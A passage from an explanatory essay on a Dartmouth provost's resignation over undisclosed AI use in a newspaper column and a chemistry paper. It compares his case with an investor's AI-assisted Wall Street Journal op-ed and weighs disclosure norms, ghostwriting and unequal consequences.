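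The same post describes a proposal by Carson Gross, a computer scientist at Montana State University. Programmers who use LLMs would save a written description of what they wanted the software to do alongside the generated code, so that others could see who contributed what. Writers could do something similar with their first drafts. If Schnell had released his own draft of the *Post* column, he could have quickly answered Warner's suggestion that he had moved towards fully automated writing.

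### Are AI columns any worse than ghostwritten ones?

The named author of an opinion piece often didn't write it anyway. In *AI commentaries are an abomination*, the media critic Kennedy described how a politician, executive or charity head talks to a staff member or consultant, who writes the piece for the named author to approve. Kennedy called such bylines deceptive. He cited the historian Michael Socolow, who has written that *The New York Times* created the op-ed page to give members of the community a voice.

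Kennedy used his comparison with ghostwriting to criticise newspapers for "slipshod standards" that long predate ChatGPT. He wrote that he was not defending AI writing.

Someone defending Schnell could still use the comparison to ghostwriting. If readers accept a senator's column that an aide wrote, it is hard to see why they should object to a provost who drafted his own and had ChatGPT polish it. If Schnell's account is accurate, he did more of the writing than many politicians do. The *Post*'s rule, as Semafor quoted it, doesn't mention ghostwriters, so it apparently would have allowed a publicist to write the whole column but not allowed Schnell to run a grammar check.

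That strange result is a good reason for the *Post* to rethink its rule, but it doesn't justify a contributor ignoring the rule without telling anyone. The comparison also helps him much less with the chemistry paper, because scientific journals expect named authors to have done the work and to acknowledge people who helped.

### Why did the *Journal* defend Druckenmiller?

*The Wall Street Journal* had to take a position on AI-written opinion pieces in the same month as Schnell's column. On Monday 24 August, it published a piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticising his former protégé, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for deciding to buy back more long-term government bonds to lower their yields. Readers ran the piece through Pangram, which labelled it as AI-written. When a reporter asked him about it, Druckenmiller said, "of course I used AI", according to NOTUS's *Billionaire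 Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. Semafor's analysis, which named Schnell, came out two days after the column.

The *Journal* defended Druckenmiller, saying he had not violated its policies, according to Nover (2026) in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*. Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026) reported that Paul Gigot, the paper's opinion editor, applied his test of original argument and standing, and added that the paper had had a relationship with Druckenmiller "for many years".

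Gigot then wrote a column of his own. He held his staff to a much stricter standard than his contributors, and told readers that the staff were "not subcontracting our ideas or prose" to a machine. Talking Biz News' *Much ado about artificial intelligence* quoted the passage, in which he added that young writers who won't learn to write for themselves should leave the business. But he considered outside contributors a different case because they "aren't professional writers". Many of them already employ speechwriters, and he asked, "How different is that from using AI to streamline an essay?" (NextDraft's *By and Byline* reproduced the line.)

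He also doubted that editors could usefully question every contributor about exactly how they had used a chatbot, according to a summary of the column in the Greek newspaper To Vima. He thought Druckenmiller's real offence, in his critics' eyes, was admitting that he had used one.

Gigot has a point that a label such as "AI-assisted" is vague, since it could cover anything from correcting a comma to writing a whole draft. But an author can be more specific. Schnell's October email to the chemistry journal, though incomplete, listed several separate tasks in one sentence. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) accepted the comparison with ghostwriting and joked that AI was "replacing one form of slop with another". It still argued that newspapers like the *Journal* should tell readers when AI has contributed substantially to an article.

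### Why did only Schnell lose his job?

Pangram gave both columns a score of 100%, but the two men were in different positions:

| | Druckenmiller | Schnell |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's rule | The *Journal* said he had broken none | The *Post* barred AI in guest columns |
| His explanation | He writes everything with AI | He refined a few arguments and checked the grammar |
| His job | Head of an investment firm he founded | Provost, answerable to Dartmouth's president |
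| What happened next | His editor defended him | A committee reviewed his writing |

The newspapers' rules explain why Gigot could defend Druckenmiller so easily, but not why only Schnell left his job. If Druckenmiller had published in the *Post*, he would have broken its rule too, but he would almost certainly still be running his firm. Schnell answered to a president and faced professors who were about to hold a no-confidence vote.

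If Schnell had sent his column to the *Journal* instead, Gigot might have defended him too, and the committee would have had one fewer violation. It would still have had the chemistry paper and his incomplete explanations of it. Gigot's argument about amateurs doesn't help much with the paper. Schnell was an amateur columnist, but writing research papers was part of his profession, which puts him closer to Gigot's staff than to Druckenmiller.

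Druckenmiller was also blunter about what he had done. Neither man told readers before publication, but Druckenmiller's answer left little to uncover later. Schnell admitted using ChatGPT, but the committee found that his later descriptions of his AI use to Beilock and the journal were incomplete or wrong.

Dhawan (2026), in *AI writing is A-ok if you’re a billionaire*, argued that the public applies a double standard to such cases. The article appeared in *Fortune* on 9 September, before the student newspaper published its investigation, and did not discuss Schnell. Dhawan observed that two novelists had lost lucrative book deals after accusations of AI use, while a third kept hers with the help of firm denials and devoted fans. She wrote that Druckenmiller had only clients and readers who cared about his financial views.

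Her examples suggest that the penalty depends a good deal on who has power over the writer. The examples also vary in seriousness. One reviewer admitted that an AI tool had added passages to his *New York Times* book review that closely resembled someone else's review. A book about AI included made-up quotations attributed to real people. Readers would object to copied passages and invented quotations whoever wrote them. The committee reported neither in its summary of Schnell's case.

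So Schnell can fairly complain that Druckenmiller, a richer man, faced milder consequences for a similar column. That could mean Schnell was treated too harshly or Druckenmiller too leniently. Dhawan wanted the same rule for everybody. She proposed that all published writing include "proof of sweat", a note on where the ideas came from, what AI did and what thinking the human did.

### If many people do it, was it wrong?

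Schnell was hardly unusual in having a chatbot help with his writing. According to the survey Palmer cited, 65% of chief academic officers, his counterparts at other institutions, use AI to draft campus messages.

Opinion writers use AI too. Pangram flagged at least some AI text in about 16% of Semafor's guest columns. A 2025 study of American newspapers by Jenna Russell and colleagues found AI text far more often in opinion pieces than in news. That makes sense, because newspapers take many opinion pieces from outsiders whose writing they can't supervise.

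Rey Agudo listed presidents and provosts at universities including Purdue, Harvard and the University of Chicago who had promoted AI in op-eds and speeches. He didn't suggest that they had used AI to write those op-eds and speeches.

None of these figures measures what the committee criticised. Campus messages usually have no publisher or disclosure rule, and the survey figure doesn't show how many of those provosts tell their readers that they use AI.

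How common AI use is would matter more if readers already assumed that columnists used it, but in August they had little reason to. Many readers also seem to mind AI writing. According to Semafor, by late August users had clicked LinkedIn's button for reporting apparent "AI slop" more than a million times.

The figures do support Schnell's case on the punishment. If many authors leave out disclosures and only one loses his job, he has reason to feel unlucky, and a warning or a correction might have seemed fairer for a first offence. But that doesn't make the silence right. An editor who asks contributors to confirm that they used no AI needs a true answer from each of them, even if many others have lied.

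### Was the problem concealment, or his position?

After the resignation, some writers on higher education were more concerned with disclosure than with the use of AI itself. On 2 November, Palfrey declined to judge the Dartmouth case but wrote that "disclosure is crucial". His examples ranged from a scholar who asks Claude for comments to one who has an LLM write a whole law review article from a few notes and submits it word for word without saying so. He called the second case "a big problem".

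Schnell's chemistry paper falls between Palfrey's examples. Schnell asked Claude for comments, as in the harmless example, but also had it edit the manuscript heavily. No public evidence shows that an LLM wrote the whole paper. Palfrey asked how much AI use an author can "cure" by disclosing it. Disclosure would probably have cured nearly all the AI use in the chemistry paper, but not in the *Post* column.

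The argument about leadership applies to Schnell but would not apply to an ordinary professor who did the same thing. Beilock made it in Dartmouth's message announcing the resignation, writing that she expected senior leaders to hold themselves to "the highest standards". Rey Agudo called the committee's report "damning", but he was also unimpressed by universities that claim to lead on AI. According to the line under his headline, buying a subscription to an AI product and publishing "an AI think piece somewhere" hardly counts as leadership.

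An appeal to high standards can be so vague that a president could use it to remove anyone who had become an embarrassment. It is more convincing when the lapse concerns the person's duties. For a finance director, hiding expenses is a more serious professional lapse than getting a parking ticket. Schnell's lapse was of the more serious kind because academic integrity was among his duties.

Even so, one undisclosed column would be a weak reason for a provost to leave. He could have apologised, asked the *Post* to add a note and sent the journal a complete correction. What came later makes the case for his departure much stronger, especially his limited cooperation with the committee and the email to the journal that left out Claude. Hendershott's comparison with a copy editor doesn't address either.

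Schnell denied the allegations and said he had not had an adequate opportunity to respond, according to Palfrey, who linked to a *Washington Post* report of 31 October. Schnell had already admitted using AI, so he was presumably denying that he had relied on it too much or hidden it.

The record partly supports him. The committee worked quickly and never met him, and Beilock published its report the day after receiving it, which left little time for a reply. But he did not make himself available when the committee asked to meet, according to Dartmouth's report, and he had given Beilock a written explanation before the review began.
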